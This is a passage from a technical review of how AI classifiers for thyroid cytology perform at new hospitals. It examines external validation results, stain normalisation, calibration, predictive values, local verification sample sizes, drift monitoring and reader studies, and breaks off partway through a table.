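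The program's results at the external centres were as follows. The slide counts are estimates from the widths of the published intervals, and they total almost exactly the 2,016 slides tested.

| External centre | Slides (estimate) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Cancer Hospital | 190 | 79.5% (73.8–85.3%) | 93.1% (89.5–96.7%) |
| West China Hospital, Chengdu | 180 | 79.0% (73.0–84.9%) | 93.3% (89.7–97.0%) |
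| Affiliated Hospital of Nantong University | 210 | 77.1% (71.4–82.8%) | 92.5% (89.0–96.1%) |
| Huayin Health Medical Group, Guangzhou | 1,440 | 81.6% (79.6–83.6%) | 93.8% (92.6–95.1%) |

Sensitivity was two to eight points lower than at the training hospitals, a modest loss if the developers calculated it in the same way. More than 70% of the external slides came from Huayin, a company in the same city as Nanfang Hospital, with staff among the study's authors. The true confidence intervals are wider than reported. At each centre, the intervals for sensitivity and specificity imply the same number of slides, although sensitivity depends only on the suspicious and malignant ones. If half of Nantong's slides were positive, the interval for its sensitivity would be about 69% to 85%.

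The external centres used ThinPrep or SurePath with Papanicolaou stain, and the training set included both combinations. The test therefore shows that the program could handle slides from new laboratories and patients when they were prepared and stained in the same ways as the training slides.

The developers also ran two narrower comparisons. The first used 2,000 images of SurePath slides, the type of preparation used at Nanfang, digitised in four ways. The program did best on two sets of scans that appear to come from the same Shengqiang machine, slightly better at 40× than at 20×, and worse on scans from two other machines at 40×, so the make of scanner seems to have mattered more than the magnification. It is unclear from the description whether these were 500 slides scanned four times, which would isolate the effect of the scanner, or four different sets of slides. In the second comparison,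 they scanned 1,500 slides covering the three preparations on one Hamamatsu machine. This rules out the scanner as a cause of any differences, but the preparations still came from different hospitals, with different patients and cytologists.

To correct some of the errors, the developers trained a second classifier to predict whether a nodule has the BRAF V600E mutation. It is used only when the main program assigns V, and it changes the result to VI if it predicts the mutation and to II if it does not. They tested it on 548 Nanfang slides that they already knew the program had wrongly placed in V. It corrected 159 of the 363 that belonged in II and 126 of the 185 that belonged in VI, or 52% in total. Choosing between II and VI at random would have corrected about half, because one of the two was right for every slide.

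The add-on turned the other 48% into worse errors, moving 204 benign slides from suspicious to malignant and 59 malignant ones from suspicious to benign. In routine use it would also leave no slides in category V, because it would reclassify even those that the main program had correctly placed there. The test didn't measure this effect because it included only known errors.

### Two hospitals in Vietnam

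The drop in performance was much larger in a Vietnamese study. In *ThyroidEffi 1.0*, Pham-Ngoc, Vu-Tien and colleagues (2025) built a small network that classifies a single microscope photograph per patient as benign, suspicious or malignant. They photographed samples from 1,804 patients at 108 Military Central Hospital in Hanoi, all with Diff-Quik stain and a 40× objective, and trained the network on 1,262 of these patients. From July 2024 onwards, they collected samples from 1,015 patients at a second hospital, Hung Viet, a thyroid cancer centre in northern Vietnam. Cytologists there were meant to diagnose without regard to the network's output. Each AUROC below measures how well the network separates one class from the other two.

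| Cytologists' class | AUROC, home | AUROC, Hung Viet | Correct, home | Correct, Hung Viet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.98 | 0.95 | 57 of 61 (93%) | 261 of 300 (87%) |
| Suspicious | 0.95 | 0.74 | 85 of 96 (89%) | 143 of 315 (45%) |
| Malignant | 0.96 | 0.84 | 98 of 115 (85%) | 292 of 400 (73%) |

About 70% of the program's errors at Hung Viet (220 of 319) were confusions between suspicious and malignant slides. These errors are less dangerous than calling a suspicious or malignant slide benign, because most patients in either class are candidates for surgery. The program made the more dangerous error for 2 of 211 patients at its home centre (0.9%) and 60 of 715 at Hung Viet (8.4%), although its AUROCs for benign slides were similar (0.98 and 0.95).

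The definition of the middle class is unclear. According to the abstract and methods, it contains only category V, but the results tables label it "Indeterminate/Suspicious", a name that would also fit categories III and IV. Pham-Ngoc and colleagues posted two versions of the paper eight days apart in April 2025, and the wording may be left over from a change of definition. If the two hospitals assigned cases to the middle class differently, part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.74 would come from that difference rather than from the images. The second test set contains exactly 300 benign and 400 malignant cases, which suggests that the team filled quotas, although they describe the collection as prospective.

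Pham-Ngoc and colleagues list patients, equipment, slide preparation and stain, cytologists' habits and changes over time as possible causes of the drop in performance, but acknowledge that they have not separated them. They do not state which stain or camera Hung Viet used. The program's performance fell most in distinguishing category V from VI, where cytologists' habits differ, and least in recognising benign slides, where they agree more. A shift in labelling would produce this pattern, but so could a change of stain that blurred the nuclei, because the number and clarity of abnormal nuclei separate V from VI.

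Pham Ngoc (2026), in *TAM-Chain*, returned to the same two hospitals with a program designed to recognise its own doubts. It examines each case at 10×, then 20×, then 40×, using the ThyroidEffi network. At each step it calculates the entropy of its three class probabilities:

H = −(p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₅ log₂ p₅ + p₆ log₂ p₆)

Here p₂, p₅ and p₆ are the probabilities of categories II, V and VI. H is 0 when the program gives one category a probability of 1, and about 1.585 when it gives all three the same probability. If H is below a threshold, the program decides alone. If H is still above the threshold after the 40× step, a cytologist decides. Pham Ngoc used 236 home patients to find the highest threshold that produced no false negatives, meaning no V or VI case was called benign. That threshold was 0.001, and H falls below it only when one category has a probability above 99.99%.

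| | Home test (235 patients) | Hung Viet (1,015 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, full program | 0.974 | 0.703 |
| Macro F1, 10× alone | 0.970 | 0.700 |
| Cases referred to a cytologist | 44.65% | 66.84% |
| False negatives among cases decided alone | 0% | 3.83% (1.16–7.07%) |

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and macro F1 is its plain average over the three classes. It covers every case, using the program's guess for referred cases. At Hung Viet, the three-step design did no better on macro F1 than the 10× images alone. Pham Ngoc takes the poor results at 40× there as evidence that fine nuclear detail is especially vulnerable to new stains and scanners, but the score fell slightly more at 10× (27.0 points) than at 40× (26.5 points).

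The referral rule was more useful. Its referral rate rose by half at the new hospital, and a laboratory can track that rate without knowing the diagnoses, so a rise could warn it that something has changed. But the rule did not keep the remaining decisions safe. The 3.83% false-negative rate fits seven false negatives among 183 suspicious or malignant cases, or one in 26, although the program's stated chance of error was less than one in 10,000. The rate of zero at the home hospital is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on perhaps 100 suspicious or malignant cases and is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

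The home scores may also be unreliable. ThyroidEffi had a macro F1 of 0.892 at home and 0.68 at Hung Viet. In *TAM-Chain*, the same type of network, using the 10× images alone, scored nearly eight points higher than ThyroidEffi at home but only about two points higher at Hung Viet. The home test set had also changed, from 272 patients to 235. The larger gain at home could be due to leakage if the network had trained on some of the patients in the new test set, though easier test patients or better training might also have raised the score.

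### Designs that can isolate a cause

These studies differ greatly in what their results can prove. The best way to compare them is by what each design keeps constant.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Thyroid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slide, two devices | Patient, cells, stain, label | Scanner or camera | Assaad and colleagues |
| One aspirate, two preparations | Patient, nodule, label | Preparation and often stain | None among these studies |
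| One set of slides, two groups of cytologists | Patient, cells, slide | Labelling | The Polish readers, without a program |
| Several laboratories, one scanner | Scanner | Preparation, stain, patients, cytologists | AI-TFNA's 1,500 slides |
| A laboratory held out of development | The program | Everything else | Hung Viet; AI-TFNA's four external centres |

Only the first three isolate a cause. Testing on slides from a held-out laboratory measures the total drop in performance that a new user might face. This is the most important number for a buyer, but it does not show a developer what to fix.

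Li and Wang recommend paired preparations for studying the change between liquid-based slides and conventional smears. They consider it unproven that every program trained on ThinPrep, a liquid-based method, fails on smears. To make a pair, the doctor smears part of the aspirate and rinses the rest into a vial for the liquid-based slide. The smear may take most of the cells, so the study should alternate which preparation gets the first drop.

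The designs can also be combined. At Hung Viet, the team could photograph 200 of the slides again on the home hospital's microscope and have the home cytologists label them without seeing the original diagnoses. If the new photographs restored most of the lost accuracy, the main cause would be imaging, whereas if the new labels did, it would be differences in how the cytologists labelled the slides. Any remaining loss would come from patients, preparation or stain. This would need no new patients and perhaps a few weeks of work.

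### Remedies and their measured gains

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours each image to match a reference. Negrelli and colleagues describe two standard methods. The Reinhard method works in a colour space modelled on human vision, where it shifts each channel to the mean and spread of the reference:

new value = (old value − m) × (s_ref / s) + m_ref

Here m and s are the image's mean and standard deviation, and m_ref and s_ref are the reference's. The Macenko method converts brightness into the amount of light absorbed, estimates the colour of each dye from the image, and replaces these colours with the reference's. Noise, uneven light and overlapping cells can cause errors.

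Both methods assume that images are fairly uniform in make-up, as they are in histology, where tissue fills most of the picture. In cytology, the amount of empty background varies from patch to patch. Suppose nuclei have a brightness of 30 and the background 90 on every slide. A reference patch that is half nuclei has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, while a patch with 10% nuclei has a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 18. Normalising the second patch to the reference with the Reinhard method changes the background from 90 to 70 and the nuclei from 30 to −30, which the computer displays as pure black. This removes the chromatin detail, even though the two patches were stained identically. Newer methods use neural networks to learn the colour change, but Negrelli and colleagues warn that these need extensive checks to ensure they do not alter diagnostic features.

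AI-TFNA addresses this problem with image appearance migration (IAM). IAM uses the part of the slide that contains cells to adjust the appearance of the whole slide, instead of each patch, and bring it closer to that of Nanfang's SurePath slides. In tests at Zhengzhou, Shenzhen, Fujian, West China and Nantong, it reportedly raised sensitivity by 1.90 percentage points and specificity by 8.12. Fujian, West China and Nantong had contributed nothing to training, so IAM is the only remedy in these studies tested on thyroid slides from unseen centres.

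The 8.12-point gain in specificity is hard to interpret because specificity at the external centres was already about 93%, leaving room for a gain of only about 7 points. Either the 93% includes the correction, and specificity without it was nearer 85%, or the 8.12 points come from some other comparison. Huayin, the largest external centre, was not among the five centres. The developers also warn that the method needs adapting to haematoxylin and eosin, the stain used at Shenzhen, because a mistake in finding the cells can distort the colours.

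Augmentation has the best-controlled result, a rise from 0.895 to 0.960 on phone images, but that test involved a change of camera and does not show how well augmentation works on another laboratory's slides. Pham-Ngoc and colleagues used a different kind of augmentation, turning each training photograph into 34 images by cropping it and marking clusters of cells. This raised the home macro F1 of their chosen network from 0.856 to 0.892. They hoped it would imitate variations in stain and lighting, but crops keep the original colours, and the program's performance still fell sharply at Hung Viet. They did not report how the network performed there without augmentation, so its effect on that hospital's images is unknown.

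Local fine-tuning continues the training on a modest number of labelled slides from the new hospital. In principle it can correct for differences in stain, scanner and patients at once, but it also trains the program to reproduce the local cytologists' habits, including their mistakes. The hospital then becomes a development centre, so the program needs to be tested on a separate group of its patients. Li and Wang treat fine-tuning as a possible solution that still needs independent testing. Pham-Ngoc and colleagues suggest a similar approach, continuous learning from new data, but have not tried it at Hung Viet.

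Recolouring cannot fix blurred cells, which caused some of AI-TFNA's errors against histology, because the scanner never captured the missing detail. Negrelli and colleagues suggest scanning smears with a wide focal range and liquid-based slides with a narrow one. Recording many focal planes solves the problem more thoroughly, but it makes scanning slower and the files much larger.

Nitta and colleagues have largely removed those obstacles with a scanner that records up to 40 planes, one micrometre apart, and compresses the images as it works. Scanning ten planes of a SurePath slide takes about three minutes and produces 500 to 800 megabytes at medium compression, although the cells on such a slide cover a much smaller area than those on a smear. On 1,124 cervical slides from four centres, their program's AUROC was 0.86–0.91 for detecting low-grade or worse abnormalities and 0.89–0.97 for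 high-grade ones. Results were similar for SurePath and ThinPrep, which is encouraging for thyroid laboratories, but the study's only thyroid material is an illustrative scan of a follicular carcinoma. The team also did not run the program on single-plane images of the cervical slides, so the contribution of the extra planes is unknown.

Foundation models might reduce the need for all this correction. These large networks learn general features from huge collections of images, usually without diagnoses, before developers adapt them to a particular task. A network trained on images from hundreds of stains and scanners should depend less on any one of them. The AI-TFNA paper cites successes in histology, such as UNI and CHIEF, but describes cytology models as underdeveloped because cells overlap, their shapes vary and the data sets are small. A fair thyroid test would train the same simple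 classifier on features from a foundation model and from an ordinary network, then compare how much performance each loses at a hospital whose images were not used to train either.

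## Thresholds, calibration and testing at a new hospital

A laboratory runs a classifier at one threshold, and the AUROC does not determine the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. Suppose a program's scores for benign slides follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for malignant slides follow a normal distribution with mean 2.32 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.95, and a threshold of 1.48 gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. Suppose also that a second hospital's scanner produces slightly paler nuclei, which lowers every score by 0.5, and a third hospital's scanner produces slightly darker nuclei, which raises every score by 0.5.

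| Hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity at 1.48 | Specificity at 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 80% | 93% |
| Second (scores 0.5 lower) | 0.95 | 63% | 98% |
| Third (scores 0.5 higher) | 0.95 | 91% | 84% |

The model misses 37 of every 100 cancers at the second hospital instead of 20, an increase the AUROC does not show. Lowering the threshold there to 0.98 eliminates the increase. However, the hospital needs local slides with known diagnoses to choose that threshold, and other local slides to test it.

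Changes in sensitivity and specificity show whether a new threshold can help. If sensitivity has fallen and specificity has risen, the scores have probably shifted in the same direction. If both have fallen, the program is ranking slides less well and no threshold will restore both. The network that Pham-Ngoc and colleagues tested at Hung Viet appears to be the second case, since it correctly identified a smaller share of both the suspicious and malignant cases and the benign ones there.

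Pham Ngoc set the entropy threshold at the same home hospital, choosing the loosest value that gave no false negatives there. The threshold therefore depended on the few patients who happened to be hardest to classify, and it did not hold at Hung Viet.

A frozen threshold can also make a system refer too many cases. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks on ultrasound images, not cytology slides. The system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if their average probability of cancer is neither low nor high. Otherwise it advises for or against aspiration. On its development collection of 5,000 images, it had an AUROC of 0.94 and referred 31% of images. With all settings unchanged, it had an AUROC of 0.79 on 614 images from another collection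 and referred 84%. It gave few wrong automatic answers there because it answered only 16% of images automatically. The development files contain no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may be on both sides of the internal split, and the 0.94 may be too high.

### Calibration

Many classifiers output a probability. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and actual outcomes. If a program is well calibrated, about 30% of the slides it scores at 30% are malignant. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, show why this matters with an example from heart disease. Two models that predict ten-year risk had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, in two million British patients. Using the usual 20% threshold, doctors would have picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 with the first model and 206 with the second. The second model's predicted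 risks were too high, despite its slightly higher AUROC.

Two numbers summarise calibration. With logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds, statisticians fit the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to a real risk of 81%, and a predicted 5% to a real 19%. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. A full calibration curve, which compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range, needs more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, and accept the intercept and slope alone in smaller samples.

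The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies in the ultrasound study grew from 1.4 to 19 percentage points on the second collection. Part of this was predictable, because 71.5% of the development images showed cancers and only 38.4% of the new ones did. If the cancers look the same in both places, and so do the benign nodules, a correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

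Here π₁ and π₂ are the proportions of cases that are cancer in the old and new places. For these two collections, the odds should fall to a quarter of their original value, so a predicted risk of 70% should become 37%. The correction doesn't reverse the drop in AUROC because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

Adjusting for prevalence can also move predictions in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries, developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it, so the adjustment would have raised every prediction. But the predictions were already too high, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Something other than prevalence had changed, and detecting it required local outcomes.

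Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities using outcomes from the new hospital. The simplest method re-estimates only the intercept, and the next simplest re-estimates the intercept and slope. Neither changes how the model ranks slides, so the AUROC stays the same. Refitting the whole model is the largest adjustment and needs far more data. A hospital that recalibrates also has to reconsider its threshold. Suppose half the slides were malignant where the model was developed, but only 10% are at the new hospital. After recalibration for this difference, a score of 90% becomes 50%. If the laboratory still calls slides positive above 50%, it will flag only those that originally scored above 90%, and sensitivity will drop.

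For indeterminate nodules, Li and Wang ask for separate calibration in categories III and IV, because pooling two groups with different risks can hide errors in both. They also want two thresholds fixed in advance, a low one chosen for sensitivity to rule cancer out and a high one chosen for specificity and positive predictive value to rule it in. Nodules with scores between the two would go to repeat sampling or further review.

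### Prevalence and predictive values

A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value. It depends on the sensitivity s, the specificity c and the prevalence π, the share of positive cases among those tested:

PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

NPV = c(1 − π) / [c(1 − π) + (1 − s)π]

Two hospitals might each test 1,000 nodules with a model that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%, close to the results of AI-TFNA at its four external centres.

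| | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 400 |
| False positives | 63 | 35 |
| False negatives | 20 | 100 |
| True negatives | 837 | 465 |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 92% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 82% |

At the first hospital, nearly half the positive results are false. At the second, a positive result is reliable, but more than one in six patients the program clears has the disease. Sadib and colleagues did the same calculation for their ultrasound system. As prevalence rose from 5% to 70%, the positive predictive value of its advice to aspirate rose from 29% to 95%, and the negative predictive value of its advice not to aspirate fell from 99.95% to 97.93%. These calculations hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes. They often don't, because a hospital with more cancers usually has a different mixture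 of cancers.

The prevalence of malignancy differs between hospitals partly because cancer centres receive patients whom other doctors already suspect of having cancer. At 108 Military Central Hospital in Hanoi, where Pham-Ngoc and colleagues trained their network, 43% of the 1,804 patients were in the malignant class and 27% in the benign one. A clinic that aspirates nodules found by chance would see proportions closer to the reverse.

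The prevalence of malignancy also depends on the ultrasound criteria used to select nodules for sampling and on how local cytologists assign categories. Tralongo and colleagues note that the risk of malignancy in categories III and IV still varies widely between sites, because the criteria for assigning these categories are subjective and local prevalence differs. If a hospital uses a program only on its category III slides, its own cytologists therefore partly determine the prevalence of malignancy among the cases the program assesses.

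### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether using a program is better than ignoring it. Net benefit does so by putting missed cancers and false alarms on one scale. It begins with a judgement, the risk of cancer, t, at which an operation becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would operate at a risk of 20% accepts four operations on benign nodules to remove one cancer, so each false positive costs a quarter of a true positive. In general, for n patients,

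net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. A decision curve plots this quantity for a range of t, alongside the two simple policies of operating on everyone and on no one. The table uses the same program as before. The figures are per 1,000 nodules, and operating on no one always scores 0.

| Prevalence | t | Follow the program | Operate on everyone |
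|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 73 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 64 | −125 |
| 50% | 10% | 396 | 444 |
| 50% | 20% | 391 | 375 |

In the table, following the program beats operating on everyone only if the risk after a negative result is below t, the risk at which the doctor would operate. It beats operating on no one only if the risk after a positive result is above t. At 50% prevalence, the risk after a negative result is 18%, so a doctor who would operate at a risk of 10% does better to operate on everyone than to follow the program.

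Li and Wang recommend decision curves for choosing candidate thresholds, but see no basis for a universal cut-off. Decision curves also have a particular weakness in thyroid cancer because they give the program equal credit for detecting every cancer in the reference standard, including overdiagnosed ones.

### Reporting variation between centres

A pooled figure from several hospitals describes none of them. A more useful report has three parts: each centre's estimate with its interval, a random-effects summary and a prediction interval. A random-effects model assumes that each centre has its own true value, and that these values are scattered around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. The model estimates τ from how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce. With k centres, the 95% prediction interval for the true value at a new one is

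μ ± t(k − 2) × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of μ and t(k − 2) is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. It is 12.7 for three centres, 4.3 for four and 2.1 for twenty.

AI-TFNA's sensitivities at its four external centres ranged from 77.1% to 81.6%. Applying the method to these figures and their published intervals gives a summary sensitivity of 80.8%, with a prediction interval of 77% to 85%. The estimated τ is zero because the four results differ by no more than chance would explain. This is reassuring about a fifth centre like the other four, but Huayin alone has 74% of the weight in the summary, and four centres cannot rule out real variation.

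ThyroPower's summary AUROC for category V and above across its three external hospitals is an excellent 0.981, with τ about 0.013. The prediction interval for a fourth hospital runs from 0.78 to the maximum of 1. Most of that width comes from the multiplier of 12.7, which is large because three hospitals provide little information about how much hospitals vary in general.

Adding patients at the same hospitals would reduce the standard error (SE) but not the standard deviation between hospitals (τ). If the true AUROCs had a τ of 0.05, the 95% prediction interval for a new hospital could not be narrower than about ±0.10, however many studies were done. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, present external validation as a way to see this variation.

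Calibration varies even more than ranking. For the COVID-19 model tested on 24 groups of patients, Van Calster and colleagues give a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. At a new hospital, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or about half as many.

### The size of a local verification

Local verification is a test of the classifier on a hospital's own cases before the hospital uses it. Its size depends mainly on the number of positive cases. To estimate a proportion p to within ±d with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

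n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 139 positive cases. At 10% prevalence, that would take about 1,390 consecutive nodules, or nearly three years for a laboratory that reads 500 aspirates a year. A margin of 10 points needs only 35 positive cases, or about 350 nodules.

If a program misses none of n positive cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so a program that misses none of 60 could still have a miss rate of about 5%. Testing on 60 positives also won't reliably detect a poor program. If a hospital rejects any program that misses 11 or more of them, it will wrongly reject a program with a true sensitivity of 90% about 3% of the time, but it will accept one with a true sensitivity of 80% about a third of the time.

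The hospital can scan 240 archived slides instead of 1,390 by taking its last 139 positive cases and its last 101 negative ones. The 101 negative cases are enough to estimate a specificity of 93% to within 5 points. The cases within each group must be consecutive, so that nobody picks the clearest slides. Because the sample's prevalence is artificial, the hospital has to calculate predictive values from the formulas above with its real prevalence. Old slides may also have faded, or been prepared with a stain that the laboratory has since replaced.

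The available labels also depend on how the hospital defines "positive". If it means category V or VI, every slide in the archive has a label. If it means cancer on histology, only patients who had surgery have one, and the hospital has to deal with partial verification on a small sample.

The Chilean test of an ultrasound program by Goens and colleagues is about as large a local verification as one public hospital can manage. Its published results imply only 33 positive nodules, so the 95% interval for the program's sensitivity runs from about 73% to 95%. A test of this size can rule out very poor performance but cannot distinguish a good program from a mediocre one.

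### Many outside centres or repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that external validation should no longer be the decisive test. They say researchers often choose outside data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will run. Hospitals differ and change, so passing at a few of them does not predict the result at the next one. A model's usefulness also depends on what local staff do with its output, which no outside data set contains. Companies also now adapt their products to each customer. Epic, for example, announced that it would tune its widely sold sepsis model to each hospital's patients after criticism of the model's local performance.

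They propose instead that the hospital first test the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording the outputs without acting on them, and compare them with the eventual diagnoses. Finally, it would fine-tune the model on these data and repeat the test at intervals. Software companies already maintain their other machine-learning products this way. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, similarly argue that a narrow focus on generalisability can lead people to overlook tools that would be useful in a particular clinical setting.

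The other side accepts much of this. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. They question journals that require an external validation in every development paper, because the rule may tempt researchers to report one favourable setting. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, proposes abolishing independent validation. He would replace it with cross-validation and bootstrapping for small samples, and with a measurement of how performance varies across settings for large ones. None of them treats a single outside test as proof. The two sides disagree over whether a tool should have to perform well at many outside centres before any hospital adopts it.

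The main argument for that requirement is that developers can gather cases that no single hospital has. Anaplastic and medullary carcinomas are so rare that most local tests will include at most one or two. Testing at many centres also exposes a bad program before release, so each hospital doesn't have to discover the fault separately. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, and adds that validation after deployment has its own challenges. For thyroid nodules, one of these is partial verification. As with the gene tests, most missed cancers go undiscovered when doctors act on benign results.

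A validation at twenty centres is expensive and tests only one version of the program, which the company may replace within a year. It also gives little evidence of how the program will perform at a hospital that uses a preparation none of the twenty used.

Recurring local validation also has weaknesses. It needs more cases, because fine-tuning uses up those from the silent phase. If each hospital tunes its own copy, the hospitals are running different programs, and their results cannot simply be pooled. The argument of Youssef and colleagues is also strongest for models whose inputs include how a hospital operates. They say that a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should arouse suspicion. The input to a thyroid classifier is images of cells, and the nuclei of papillary carcinoma have the same features in all three cities, so equal performance there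 would be reassuring. The classifier is vulnerable to differences in stain, scanner and labels, but a developer can sample much of that variation before release.

A purely local approach is hardest for a small hospital. With 200 aspirates a year at 10% prevalence, it would need seven years to collect 139 positive cases, and the program or the stain would probably have changed by then. Results from other centres can make its estimates more precise. Suppose the program finds 28 of 35 positives, a sensitivity of 80%. These cases alone are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 64% to 90%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the program is poor or the result is due to chance. If tests at many centres had shown a mean of 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points between centres, weighting the two sources by their precision would give an estimate of about 87%, with a range of roughly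 81% to 94%. Neighbouring hospitals that share a laboratory could also pool their cases, since their slides go through the same stain and scanner.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes a sensible compromise of matching the validation to where the tool will run. A model that an institution builds for itself may need only testing on later local patients and a silent trial before its clinical evaluation, while a model meant for other hospitals also needs testing at outside centres. Thyroid programs for sale to many hospitals clearly belong to the second group. Multicentre validation and local verification test different things, and the evidence favours requiring both for these programs.

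### Monitoring when diagnoses come late or never

A program that passes its local test can still deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals that were developed on patients admitted in 2003 and tracked until 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the injury became rarer, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Doctors learn quickly whether a patient's kidneys have failed. When a program calls a thyroid nodule benign, they may wait years to find out whether it was right, and for many nodules they never find out.

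A laboratory can get the quickest signals without diagnoses, by tracking the referral rate and the share of slides that the program calls inadequate, benign or malignant. At Hung Viet, Pham Ngoc's program also examined more magnifications per case (2.49 on average, against 2.02 at home). A simple control chart would catch a jump in referrals as large as the one at Hung Viet. With 100 slides a month and a usual referral rate of 45%, chance alone would rarely take the monthly rate above 60%. If the true rate jumped to 67%, the chart would raise an alarm in the first month more than nine times out of ten.

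Such an alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a new batch of stain or a new referring clinic. The laboratory could check the scanner and software by rescanning the same 50 slides every month. Any change in the scores must come from the scanner or software, because the cells are the same, but this check would miss a change in staining. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the program is safe, since it can give wrong results with high confidence without referring more cases.

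The next signal is the cytologist's category, which arrives within days. While cytologists still read every slide, the laboratory can track how often they agree with the program, provided they record their category before seeing its output. If the program clears some slides alone, a cytologist can check a random sample of them. When the cytologist finds no errors in 100 slides, the error rate among all the cleared slides is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Random sampling avoids partial verification, but the cytologist's own mistakes will still affect the result.

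Histology results arrive last, and only for some patients. Li and Wang insist that monitoring should include patients who have not had surgery. A link to a regional cancer registry would reveal some of the cancers the program missed in these patients, though only years later. A hospital can also monitor the program's calibration by comparing the average predicted risk in each category with the share of cancers found, but a new rule for surgery would change that share even if the program stayed the same.

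Li and Wang advise hospitals and manufacturers to agree before deployment on what triggers an alert, who investigates it, and how to return to an earlier version. Updates need the same care as drift, beyond what regulators require of the manufacturer. The easiest precaution is to keep the slides from the local verification and run each new version on them before it is used for patients. The hospital should add recent cases to the set every year so that it reflects the laboratory's current work.

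## Cytologists working with the software

Monitoring and local tests measure the program's performance, but in most laboratories a cytologist will still look at the slide and sign the report. The program's accuracy on its own, the cytologist's accuracy when using it, and the effect on patients are separate questions. A program that finds 95% of cancers does not improve detection if the cytologist already finds the same ones or ignores its results. Even if it leads cytologists to find more cancers, patients may not benefit if the extra ones are overdiagnosed.

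Most studies test only the program by itself. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, compares a program with the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists. This comparison can't show how pathologists would use or overrule the program, a limitation noted in its discussion. The program's role also matters, because a miss can delay a diagnosis if the program reads first and sorts the queue, but leaves the cytologist's own finding in place if the program checks slides that the cytologist has already read.

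### How a reader study works

In a reader study, several cytologists read the same slides with and without the program. Each reader is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out.

A reader may do better on a slide the second time for reasons unrelated to the program. They may remember the slide, or have got used to the viewer and the mix of cases. A washout, a gap of some weeks between the readings, lets the memory of individual slides fade, but it doesn't undo general practice. A crossover design deals with practice by having half the readers start with the program and half without. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight French pathologists read 115 slides of biopsies from the larynx twice, at least two weeks apart and in a randomly assigned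 order, and the slides had different names each time.

Reader studies often withhold the patient's age, history and ultrasound findings. This probably lowers unaided accuracy and lets the program improve it more than it could in practice.

The statistics have to allow for two kinds of chance, because different slides would have given a different result and so would different cytologists. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the program's benefit between readers, σ_S its standard deviation between slides, and σ_E the variation left over. With R readers and S slides, the standard error of the average benefit is roughly given by

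SE² = σ_R²/R + σ_S²/S + σ_E²/(R·S)

Adding slides shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Suppose a study has three readers, and the benefit varies between them with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even with unlimited slides, the standard error would be 4/√3 = 2.3 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval with three readers is 4.3, so the interval would extend about 10 points either side of the average. Treating the readers as fixed gives a narrower interval, but the result then applies only to those readers.

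### The thyroid reader studies

Wang and colleagues tested junior cytologists with and without ThyroPower, and AI-TFNA's developers tested junior and senior cytologists with and without their program. Lee and colleagues tested experienced cytopathologists using a third program in *Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Thyroid Fine-Needle Aspiration Cytology with Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024). In all three studies, accuracy rose when participants used the software.

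| Study | Material | Readers | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Probably the 537 prospective nodules | Junior; number not in the abstract | 87.7% | 94.8% | Not in the abstract |
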